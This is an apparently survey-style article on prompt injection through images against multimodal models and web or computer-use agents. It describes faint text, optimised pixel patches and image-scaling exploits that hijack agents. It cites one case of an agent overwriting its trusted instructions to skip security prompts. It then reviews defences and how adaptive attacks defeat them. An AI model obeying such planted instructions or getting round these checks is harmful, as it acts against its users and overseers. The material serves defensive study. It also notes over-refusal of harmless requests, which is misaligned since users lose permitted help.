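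The results for closely related models matter most to companies that adapt an open model and keep their version private. Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image optimised on eight near-identical models worked almost as well on a ninth, except when the ninth was the one with the extra projector stage. An attacker who knows which open model a company started from could train several variants of it and optimise an image on all of them. Keeping the final weights secret would then protect the company less than if it had built its model from scratch.

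## How do images carry instructions into assistants and agents?

A seller who alters a product photograph to mislead someone else's shopping assistant carries out a prompt injection through an image. The possible harm is greater when the assistant is an *agent*, a model connected to software that uses its output to click on web pages, edit files or send messages. The image can arrive in a web page, document, screenshot or code repository, and the user may never look at it.

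*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical web-browsing agent works. The agent's software takes a screenshot and lists the elements it could click, giving each a label such as a number. The model receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request. It replies with a command, such as a click on element 21, often with a short explanation. The software discards the explanation, finds the element with that label and clicks it. It then takes a new screenshot and repeats the process.

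In some ways an attack on an agent is harder than a jailbreak. The image has to change how the model responds to a request that the attacker didn't write, and it usually fills only part of the screen. If the attacker wants the agent to run a particular command, the model has to write it exactly, because one wrong character can make it fail. But safety training may offer less protection, because clicking on a product or copying a file is usually harmless, so the command itself may give the model no reason to refuse.

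An attacker can plant instructions in an image as text that anyone can read, as text that people overlook, or as optimised pixels. For text, the attacker only needs to control an image that the model will process, but optimising pixels has so far also required the weights of the target model or a similar one.

### Readable text

In 2023, Shayegani and colleagues found that Bard and Bing followed instructions written visibly in pictures. Current commercial models are harder to redirect this way when the user has given them a specific task. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested this in *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) with requests such as extracting a field from a form. The attacker could change only the image and had to make the model either reveal personal data or issue a harmful *tool call*, a structured command to another program. Earlier methods of writing instructions into images succeeded at most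 18% of the time on commercial models.

A much more successful attack adds one line of text to the image and uses a second language model to rewrite the line after each failure. The attacker doesn't need the target model's weights, only the ability to send it images and see its responses. The attack got GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to issue the attacker's tool call in at least 47% of cases, and it extracted personal data more often than that. On three open models, it succeeded at least 82% of the time.

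These rates count a case as a success if any attempt within the query limit works, so they overstate the chance that a single image will work. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues made only one attempt per case, without rewriting, the tool-call attack succeeded 31.7% of the time on average. An attacker with access to the same model can make many attempts beforehand, but one who doesn't know the user's request has to rely on an image made for a different request. The team reports some transfer between requests and between commercial models.

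The researchers also tested OpenClaw, an agent they connected to a public Discord channel. One image posted in the channel made the agent overwrite a file of instructions it trusted, so the image's effect lasted beyond the agent's reply to it. A later message could then make the agent run the attacker's code without the usual security prompts.

Images can also carry instructions without words. Researchers at NVIDIA report that picture puzzles and sequences of emoji-like symbols can compromise agents. A filter that only checks images for suspicious sentences would miss these attacks.

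### Text that people overlook

A third party may not want the user to see the instruction. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, wrote faint text into photographs of cats and dogs, keeping within a perturbation budget. The text told LLaVA-NeXT-72B, an open model, to name the wrong breed. The table compares the results with the best transferred pixel attack, which Zhu optimised using a smaller model or the shared image encoder:

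| Budget | Faint text, model names the chosen breed | Optimised pixels, model names the chosen breed |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Without an attack, the model answered wrongly 9% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so the model would pick any particular one about 3% of the time by chance. Compared with that baseline, the pixel attacks had a small effect and the text had a large one.

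The comparison puts the pixel attack at a disadvantage because Zhu lacked the resources to compute gradients for the large model itself. Zhu also reports the best results across several font sizes, and an attacker would have to test different sizes to find the one that works best. To show that people would overlook the text, Zhu gives an example picture rather than a test with viewers, and the text may be easier to notice when the limit on pixel changes is 32/255. Still, the result shows that a small limit on pixel changes doesn't rule out attacks that use ordinary text.

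The attack works only if the model both reads the text and follows it. Zhu found that several smaller models could read out a visible instruction when asked but didn't follow it, while larger models did follow it. Better models may therefore be easier to attack this way unless their developers also train them to ignore such instructions.

In July 2026, DeepKeep, a company that sells security software for AI, announced an attack called InkJect, which hides instructions in images that a model retrieves from a public repository (DeepKeep, 2026). In one test the company reported, a developer asked for a basic information page on a website, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access. DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible.

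This is a vendor's claim, and the press release says only that success varied across models, without giving success rates or the number of attempts. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ*, adds that all four models followed the instructions in both versions of the attack, one with nearly invisible text and one with distorted text. Both can be true if every model followed the instructions at least once in each version but some did so more often. DeepKeep says it informed OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither account includes a response from them.

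Chen, Tsai and colleagues also found that commercial models sometimes follow instructions in images, which makes the general claim plausible. The user's request may explain why DeepKeep's attack worked without the same kind of search. Someone who asks an agent to build part of a website expects it to add code, so a hidden instruction to add a login system extends the task, whereas an instruction to send private data while reading a form has to override it. Testing the same hidden instruction with broad and narrow requests would show how much the request matters.

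DeepKeep also says the models would refuse the same kind of attack if it came as text. That would suggest their defences don't fully cover images, but judging this would require the success rates for both versions. DeepKeep wrongly claims that academics had devoted little more than one paper to this kind of attack. Zhu's study of faint text appeared nine months earlier, and Chen, Tsai and colleagues list several other studies of instructions in images.

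### Optimised pixels against agents

Two studies from 2023 introduced prompt injection with optimised images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered images and sounds so that open models would output text chosen by an attacker or follow the attacker's instructions later in the conversation. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey and colleagues made a model call another program, for example to email private data to the attacker. In *MIP against Agent* (2025), Aichberger, Paren and colleagues point out that computer-using agents are harder to attack because the agent captures the image in a screenshot during a longer task, and other software processes the screenshot before the model receives it.

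Aichberger and colleagues attacked an agent that used Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision to control a Windows computer. They optimised image patches that covered about a seventh of the screen and appeared in either the desktop background or a social media post. The patch had to make the model write an exact program of 33 or 52 tokens, which would either overload the computer's memory or open a website the attacker chose.

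A patch optimised for one user request and one screenshot always worked on that combination. It also worked on 57% to 100% of other requests when the model always output its most probable next token. But it never worked when the rest of the screen changed, for example when desktop icons moved. Patches optimised on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together worked every time on new requests and screens when the model always output its most probable token, and 75% to 90% of the time when it picked tokens with normal randomness.

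A patch optimised on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision didn't work reliably on a fourth. The fourth was the 90-billion-parameter model before instruction tuning, and the three included the same model after instruction tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues found much the same problem when transferring jailbreak images between models.

Aichberger and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model wrote the target program. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, also checked whether the agent's software accepted the command and whether the computer changed as intended. They optimised patches with a budget of about 32/255 for five open models and placed them on test web pages. The goals included copying a private key, changing a settings file and stopping a service. Each model faced 120 cases:

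| Model | Wrote the target text | Software accepted the command | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The model that most reliably wrote the target text never carried out the attack. A study that measured only the first column would have ranked it as the most vulnerable. Part of the drop between the first two columns may come from the change of setting, because Liu, Sun and colleagues measured the first on stored screenshots and the second on a live web page. They note that page rendering, cropping and compression can disturb a patch.

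The overall rate of 20.3% depends heavily on one model. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 full successes, and the other four models average 11.5%. The users' requests may also have helped the attacker, because they all required the agent to open a terminal, the program for typing commands. An agent with no reason to open one might be harder to redirect. In a separate test, the patch made the model write the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position, but in none of 96 attempts elsewhere on the page. A real attacker often can't control where an image appears on someone's screen.

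Han and colleagues report far higher success against agents that browsed shopping and booking sites. Their attack changes only one product picture or profile photograph, within a perturbation limit of 16/255, to make the agent choose that item. Its success rate averaged 91.9% across four agent setups. They included only cases where the agent had chosen a different item without the attack, so each success was a changed decision. In a test that continued to the final purchase, booking or choice of provider, 86.9% of attempts succeeded, compared with 90.0% for the initial click.

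An earlier attack, Chameleon, had an average success rate of 17.4% in the same tests. It targets a fixed label, such as element 3, but the attacker's item may be element 7 the next time the page loads. Han and colleagues varied the layout and the competing items during the search, and targeted the label the attacker's item had each time. The 91.9% success rate was measured on layouts used in the search. On new layouts, success fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, so the attack doesn't depend on one arrangement of the page. It worked less well on home-service sites, which often have smaller pictures.

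The attacker's goal probably explains part of the difference between 91.9% and 20.3%. Choosing one product over another fits what the user asked for and takes a single click, while running an unrelated command requires several correct steps. Han and colleagues also designed their images to work on pages that change. In both studies, the attacker had the weights of the agent's model, so neither rate applies directly to an agent with secret weights.

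Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested two existing pixel attacks that rely on transfer, and neither produced the required personal data or tool call on any model. This doesn't conflict with the high transfer rates that Jia and colleagues found, because their images only had to change what a model perceives, not make it write an exact command. Han and colleagues' goal may lie between these two, since an agent could choose a product because the picture looks like a better match. They report that their images also worked on models they hadn't optimised against, so this kind of attack may be more likely to work on a commercial agent than one that requires an exact command.

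An image can also influence decisions without making an agent click or type anything. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that automatically rate images for quality or safety. Small pixel changes could raise these ratings, which might move an image generator up a public ranking or get a forbidden picture past a safety filter.

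The effect of an image can also be delayed. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes images that make a model recommend the attacker's chosen product or stock after more than 25 unrelated turns. This works because the image stays in the model's context throughout the conversation. The model behaves normally until the user asks about the relevant topic, so the user has little reason to connect the advice with the earlier image.

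### When the user and the model see different pictures

Software often changes an image before the model receives it. A common screen size is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, while Gemma 3 takes images of 896 by 896. If software shrinks a full screenshot to that size, each pixel the model receives represents about 2.6 screen pixels. Shrinking combines or skips pixels, which can remove details but can also create patterns that weren't visible before. The same effect can make a finely striped shirt appear to have broad bands in a small photograph.

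*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show instructions when software shrinks them, so a user who carefully inspected the original would still miss the instructions. Trail of Bits, the security company that published it, reported using such images to take user data from systems including Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. The company lists Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and the Genspark assistant among the other systems it could exploit.

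Preprocessing can also weaken an attack. In Zhu's tests, one transferred attack with a budget of 32/255 caused 21.6% wrong answers when it changed the pixels of the original photograph, and 46.2% when it changed the preprocessed version that the model receives. Part of this difference may come from small errors in Zhu's copy of the preprocessing software, and from the greater freedom of changing the final version directly. Attackers who know how an agent resizes images can account for the resizing. Aichberger and colleagues did this by including an approximation of that step in their search.

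A security filter may also miss an image's instruction even when the model can read and follow it. DeepKeep says that distorting the text defeated scanners that use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictured text into characters, and that the models could still read the text.

The mismatch can also arise when an assistant reads a page's code instead of its appearance. *Poisoned Typeface* (Paz) describes a page whose custom font showed visitors dangerous instructions while the underlying text was harmless fan fiction. In December 2025, the security company LayerX asked 11 assistants whether the page was safe, and all of them missed the danger. According to Paz, every vendor LayerX contacted except Microsoft considered the problem out of scope. This is also a vendor's account, and the visitor would carry out the harmful action rather than the assistant. Image input can sometimes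 remove a mismatch, because a model that read a screenshot of this page would have received the same words as the visitor.

### What people have found outside laboratories

Attackers already plant instructions for AI systems on the open web, but the documented cases mostly involve text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports on two surveys published in April 2026. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion web pages per month, excluding social media, and found both pranks and malicious instructions. The malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security company Forcepoint found instructions for a complete PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money.

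Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites. The surveys recorded the instructions attackers had planted but didn't measure how often agents followed them. The harm depends partly on the agent's permissions, since an agent that can only summarise pages can't make a payment.

Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, reports that white text on a white background, an old trick for influencing search engines, has turned up in a US court filing. Like instructions hidden in images, it relies on the difference between what a person notices and what a model reads.

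None of these cases involves optimised pixels, though the surveys are poor evidence that nobody has used them. Forcepoint searched web pages for telltale phrases, a method that can't find phrases inside a picture or pixel patterns that contain no words. Attackers have good reasons to prefer text, because it is easy to write, it doesn't require the model's weights, and the same text can work on many models. An attack with optimised pixels would also be hard to confirm afterwards, because an investigator might see only an ordinary picture with faint noise and would need to know which model to test it on.

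## Which defences work on image inputs, and what do they cost?

A developer can retrain the image encoder, clean or screen an image before the model receives it, change how the model responds, or restrict what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. In published tests, several of these defences have cut an attack's success rate to almost zero. How reliable these results are depends on whether the attacker knew about the defence and tried to get around it.

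*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers used *adaptive attacks*, meaning that they adjusted the attack to each defence and didn't limit its computation. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. All the attacks used text, so these rates don't carry over to images, but they are a good reason to distrust a defence that has been tested only against standard attacks.

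### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training has the best record against informed attackers, at least for small changes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied it to the encoder inside LLaVA by solving

min over φ of Σₓ max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖², where ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is a training picture, z is an altered version within the budget ε, φ_orig is the original encoder and φ is the one in training. The inner maximum is an attack that uses PGD to look for the altered picture whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding. The outer minimum changes the weights of φ to shrink that distance. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the two parts as distorting the embeddings and then teaching the encoder to preserve them.

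Suppose an embedding were a single number, and the original encoder gave a picture the value 5. If the worst altered version gets 9, the loss is (9 − 5)² = 16. A training step that lowers that value to 6 reduces the loss to 1. The attack then starts again on the updated encoder, so training always uses attacks made for the current weights.

Because the new encoder imitates the old one on ordinary pictures, a developer can put it into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model. The training took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests, along with the success rate of an attack that had to make the model write an exact sentence:

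| Encoder | Score, no attack | Score, attack at 2/255 | Score, attack at 4/255 | Exact sentence, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 2.0% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 0% |

This was a serious test, because the attacker optimised new images against each encoder and used 10,000 steps for the exact sentence. Still, zero successes in 150 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

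Stopping an attacker from choosing what the model says is easier than keeping its answers correct. With the encoder trained at 4/255, the attacker could no longer choose LLaVA's output, but an attack still cut its accuracy on one set of questions about photographs from 68.3% to 30.5%.

The loss of accuracy also varies by task. Without any attack, accuracy on those questions fell from 74.5% to 68.3%, a relative drop of about 8%. On questions that require reading text in a picture, it fell from 37.1% to 27.6%, a relative drop of about a quarter. The strokes of small letters may be among the fine details that the encoder learned to ignore. A drop that large would be a serious drawback for an assistant that reads documents or screenshots.

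Lighter training may be enough when the attacker lacks the robust encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised images on OpenFlamingo, another model that uses the original CLIP encoder, and these images cut LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5. With the encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same images, about what it normally scores on clean ones. An attacker who knew about the defence could download the public robust encoder and optimise images on that instead.

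### Robust image tokenizers

Discrete image tokens make gradient search harder, but they give little protection by themselves. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked UniTok, a tokenizer that also works as an image classifier. Its average accuracy on three datasets fell from 84.1% to zero at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

They then trained tokenizers with the same objective as Schlarmann and colleagues, applied to the vectors that a tokenizer computes before quantisation. Quantisation now helps the defender. In the earlier example with the entries 0 and 1, the tokenizer computed 0.30 for part of a picture. If training keeps that value below 0.5 under every attack, the token stays the same and the language model receives the same input as it would have without the attack.

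Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the trained tokenizers into a vision-language model built on LLaMA 2, changed nothing else, and measured its average accuracy on three sets of questions about images:

| Tokenizer | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Trained at 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| Trained at 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
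| Trained at 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| Trained at 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

Training at 4/255 gives most of the benefit for a loss of 4.4 percentage points on ordinary images. Going from 12/255 to 16/255 makes the model worse in every column. The attacks targeted the whole model, including the language model, so the attacker wasn't limited to the kind of attack used in training. They may still have been weaker than the attacks on LLaVA. On a question set both studies used, the undefended model here kept 8.5% accuracy at 4/255, while undefended LLaVA fell to zero.

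In a smaller test, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that training only the tokenizer's encoder took 1.17 seconds per example, compared with 2.56 seconds for training a whole system for one task. The whole system was more robust on the task it was trained for, with 79.4% accuracy under attack compared with 64.4%. But when they moved its tokenizer into another model for a different task, accuracy without an attack fell from 69.2% to 31.8%. With the tokenizer trained by itself, accuracy fell only to 58.0%.

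### Why small budgets don't cover every image

Adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small changes to ordinary pictures. A malicious user can instead upload an image of static, which has no harmless original for the encoder to recover. The training objective covers only photographs and slightly altered versions of them, so it doesn't constrain how the encoder represents static.

Qi and colleagues make the same objection to *robustness certification*, which proves mathematically that no change within a budget can alter a classifier's label. This is a stronger guarantee than adversarial training, which only makes such a change hard to find, but the proof still covers only the budget it assumes. They add that these methods usually need a fixed list of labels, which free text doesn't have, and that they take too much compute for large language models. Training only the encoder largely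 answers the objection about compute, but not the one about budgets.

Robustness can extend some way beyond the training budget. Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak on LLaVA-1.5 with 40 harmful requests, optimising new images for each encoder:

| Budget | Original CLIP, harmful answers | Encoder trained at 4/255, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
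| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

The robust encoder nearly eliminated the attack's effect for image perturbations up to 32/255, eight times the limit used in its training. At 64/255, the attack added ten harmful answers. The table doesn't include results for attacks with no perturbation limit. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate the robustness, because better jailbreak attacks could appear.

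A robust encoder is also unlikely to stop legible instructions, because its purpose is to represent what a picture visibly shows, including any written request. It might help against faint text, since an encoder that ignores changes of 8/255 should also ignore letters that differ from their background by no more than that. Running Zhu's faint-text attack on a robust encoder would test this.

### Cleaning the picture first

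Another approach is to alter every incoming picture in the hope of destroying whatever an attacker has added. Qi and colleagues tested DiffPure, which adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove it. The noise should drown out the attacker's pattern, and the generator should restore something close to the original. The noisy picture is

√(1 − s²) · picture + s · noise

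where s sets the strength of the noise. At s = 0.5, the picture keeps about 87% of its strength. Qi and colleagues cleaned the images they had optimised on MiniGPT-4 and repeated their test with toxicity-provoking prompts. Without an attack, the classifier flagged 34.8% of the outputs. With the attack images, it flagged these shares:

| Budget of the attack image | Not cleaned | Cleaned, s = 0.25 | Cleaned, s = 0.5 | Cleaned, s = 0.75 |
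|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Medium noise brought toxicity close to the normal level in every case. Qi and colleagues describe all three noise levels as effective, which overstates the results for the image with the smallest perturbation budget. For that image, light noise removed only about a fifth of the attack's effect and heavy noise less than a third. Oddly, this subtlest attack withstood the noise best, but each row describes a single image, so the pattern across these four may be due to chance.

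The attacker in this test didn't know about the cleaning. One who did could include it in the search for an image that still works afterwards, as Aichberger and colleagues did with the resizing of screenshots. Qi and colleagues say that DiffPure might fail against such an attack.

They also didn't measure how cleaning affects the model's answers about ordinary pictures. A generator that redraws a photograph of a dog will probably produce a recognisable dog, but it might change a digit in a photographed invoice. Running a diffusion model on every upload also takes extra computation.

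Cleaning and filtering protect only models that a company runs itself. Someone who has downloaded an open model can skip these steps and replace a robust encoder with the original, so none of these defences prevents the misuse of open weights.

### Safety training and screening

The most direct response to weak refusals on images is to train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain them. D'Incà and colleagues noted that unsafe images are difficult to collect, and training on a limited set may protect only against the attacks in that set. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o resisted plain pictures of text but not text it first had to decode. This is consistent with the concern about limited coverage, although the tests don't show what OpenAI did to defend the model.

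Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in defences that train language models on examples of text attacks. One of them, MetaSecAlign, teaches a model to ignore instructions planted in its data. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded against it 2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. They compare this with the history of image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance failed but training on attacks made for the model's current weights gave real protection.

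Too much caution is also a problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to refuse harmless requests more often when they were pictured, and a developer who measured only harmful requests would miss this.

According to Qi and colleagues, OpenAI cited their study of image jailbreaks in the *system card* (a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards) for GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model with image input. They say that OpenAI had confirmed similar threats in private testing before release and added mitigations as a result. Qi and colleagues don't say what the mitigations were or how well they worked.

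A developer can extract the text from a picture with OCR and send it to the filter that already checks typed messages, rather than rely on the model to refuse. This should catch a plainly written request, but it misses optimised pixels and picture puzzles. DeepKeep says its distorted text also got past such scanners.

A filter can read the text in an image correctly and still let it through. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters designed to detect planted instructions, including Google's commercial product Model Armor. Their attack, which used the filters' responses to improve its wording, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having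 because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

Some text filters ignore meaning and measure a prompt's *perplexity*, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly, as with the jumbled suffixes that GCG produces. Rando and colleagues found that GCG suffixes made for single requests raised the average perplexity of a prompt, while prompts with their attack images had slightly lower average perplexity than prompts with ordinary images. A filter tuned to catch GCG would therefore let these images through.

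Screening the model's answers avoids having to interpret the image, because a harmful answer is harmful however the request arrived. But classifiers differ in what they flag as harmful. Qi and colleagues ran two classifiers on the same answers to their strongest attack image, and one flagged 67.2% and the other 61.4%.

### Interrupting a harmful answer from inside

The defence called Circuit Breakers acts on a model's activations while it writes. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) argues that developers can't list every input that might lead to a harmful answer, but can describe the harmful answers themselves. The method therefore trains a model on two sets of examples with different losses:

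harmful answers: max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

harmless answers: ‖h_new − h_old‖

Here h_old is the list of activations in the original model, h_new is the list in the model being trained, and cos is their cosine similarity. Training turns the activations on harmful answers until they are at right angles to the original ones, and keeps the activations on harmless answers where they were. A model that starts a harmful answer should then fail to continue it and produce a refusal or nonsense instead.

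A defence that reacts to the model's answer could suit image attacks particularly well. Ordinary safety training depends on recognising a harmful request, which a picture can disguise. A harmful answer consists of the same words whether the request came as pixels or as text, so the defence may not need to be designed specifically for images.

The paper tested this on LLaVA-NeXT, using text examples and artificially generated image examples for training. The attacker had the model's weights and ran PGD for 1,000 steps at a budget of 32/255. With Circuit Breakers, the model answered 84% fewer of the 133 harmful requests, and its scores on two tests of ordinary ability stayed within 0.5% of the original. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers gave no protection against the same attack and lowered one ability score by 3.3%.

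Rando and colleagues went further by training Circuit Breakers on text alone and then optimising new images on the defended version of Chameleon. This table gives the attack success rates for 80 harmful requests:

| Attack | Normal Chameleon | With Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate image per request, probability version | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate image per request, embedding version | 70.0% | 3.8% |
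| Separate GCG text per request | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| One image for all requests, probability version | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| One image for all requests, embedding version | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| One GCG text for all requests | 46.3% | 1.3% |

A defence trained without images blocked nearly all the image attacks, which supports the argument for monitoring the model's answers. These tests used a stand-in for Chameleon's tokenizer, which favours the attacker.

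An attacker could probably do better than 3.8%. With the embedding version, a single image made for other requests succeeded on 8 of the 80, while images made for each request succeeded on only 3. An attacker could use that same image for any individual request, so the separate searches must have missed some images that work.

The attackers in both studies also tried, as usual, to make the model begin with an agreeable phrase. Circuit Breakers is designed to work after a harmful answer has begun, so forcing the opening is a poor way to test it. An informed attacker would try to keep the model answering to the end.

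Stronger attacks on text-only models have since broken the defence. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) attacked two of the original models by optimising their input embeddings directly. The original evaluation had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% for this kind of attack, and a few simple improvements raised both to 100%. Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% with text prompts alone.

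The embedding attack is the closer parallel to an image attack. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* calls it unrealistic for models with secret weights, because their users can't insert embeddings. But an image gives the user of an adapter-based model partial control over embeddings, and if the model is open, an attacker can also compute the gradients. The low success rates for images therefore probably reflect the weakness of the attacks at least as much as the strength of the defence. Running the same kind of adaptive attack through pixels would show how much protection the image encoder adds.

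Circuit Breakers can also make a model less useful. Rando and colleagues report that the defence often made the model produce gibberish, and they did not count answers full of special characters as successful attacks. The gibberish would matter only if it also appeared in response to harmless requests. In the original paper's tests on real conversations with text-only models, the refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3.

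A gentler version leaves the activations unchanged and uses a small extra network, called a probe, to detect signs of a harmful answer in them and stop the model. In the original paper, the best probes reduced the average attack success rate across five text conditions from about 80% to 14.3% on Mistral, compared with 11.2% for Circuit Breakers. Those attacks weren't designed to evade the probe, and an attacker may be able to do so because the probe is itself a network.

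### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Circuit Breakers offers little protection when an image makes an agent copy a file or choose a product, since neither action is harmful in itself. Defences against planted instructions therefore often check for signs that someone has changed the agent's task. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model still issues the same tool call, the call probably came from the planted text. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when it used no knowledge of MELON and 95% when it did.

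A permission limit works without detecting attacks, because the agent's software enforces it regardless of how an image influences the model. If an agent that fills in forms has no tool for sending email, an instruction to email the user's data will fail even if the model tries to follow it. The limit can also depend on what the agent has read. For example, after the agent opens an image from an unknown source, the software could block payments and outgoing messages for the rest of the task.

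This rule makes agents less useful. An agent that pays invoices has to read documents from outsiders and spend money in the same task, so a strict version of the rule would make it useless. A developer could instead allow payments only to recipients the user has already approved. The agent could then pay regular bills itself and send bills from new recipients to the user.

Permission limits also can't prevent harm done through actions the task requires. Han and colleagues altered product pictures so that shopping agents bought the attacker's item, and a shopping agent must be allowed to buy things. A spending cap would limit the loss, but the agent could still buy an item the user wouldn't have chosen.

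Asking the user to confirm important actions can catch some harmful actions that permissions allow. It should work best when the action looks wrong by itself, such as sending a stranger a message with a bank statement attached. It works less well when the agent picks a bad product that still matches the request, because the user would have to look at the alternatives to notice. Frequent requests for confirmation also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and a user who has approved fifty harmless clicks may not read the next request carefully.

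When the agent asks for confirmation, the software should display the actual command, recipient and amount, because a summary written by a fooled model may be misleading. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the files that control when it has to ask. Otherwise an image could make it remove the confirmation step, much as the image posted to OpenClaw opened a way around the usual security prompts.
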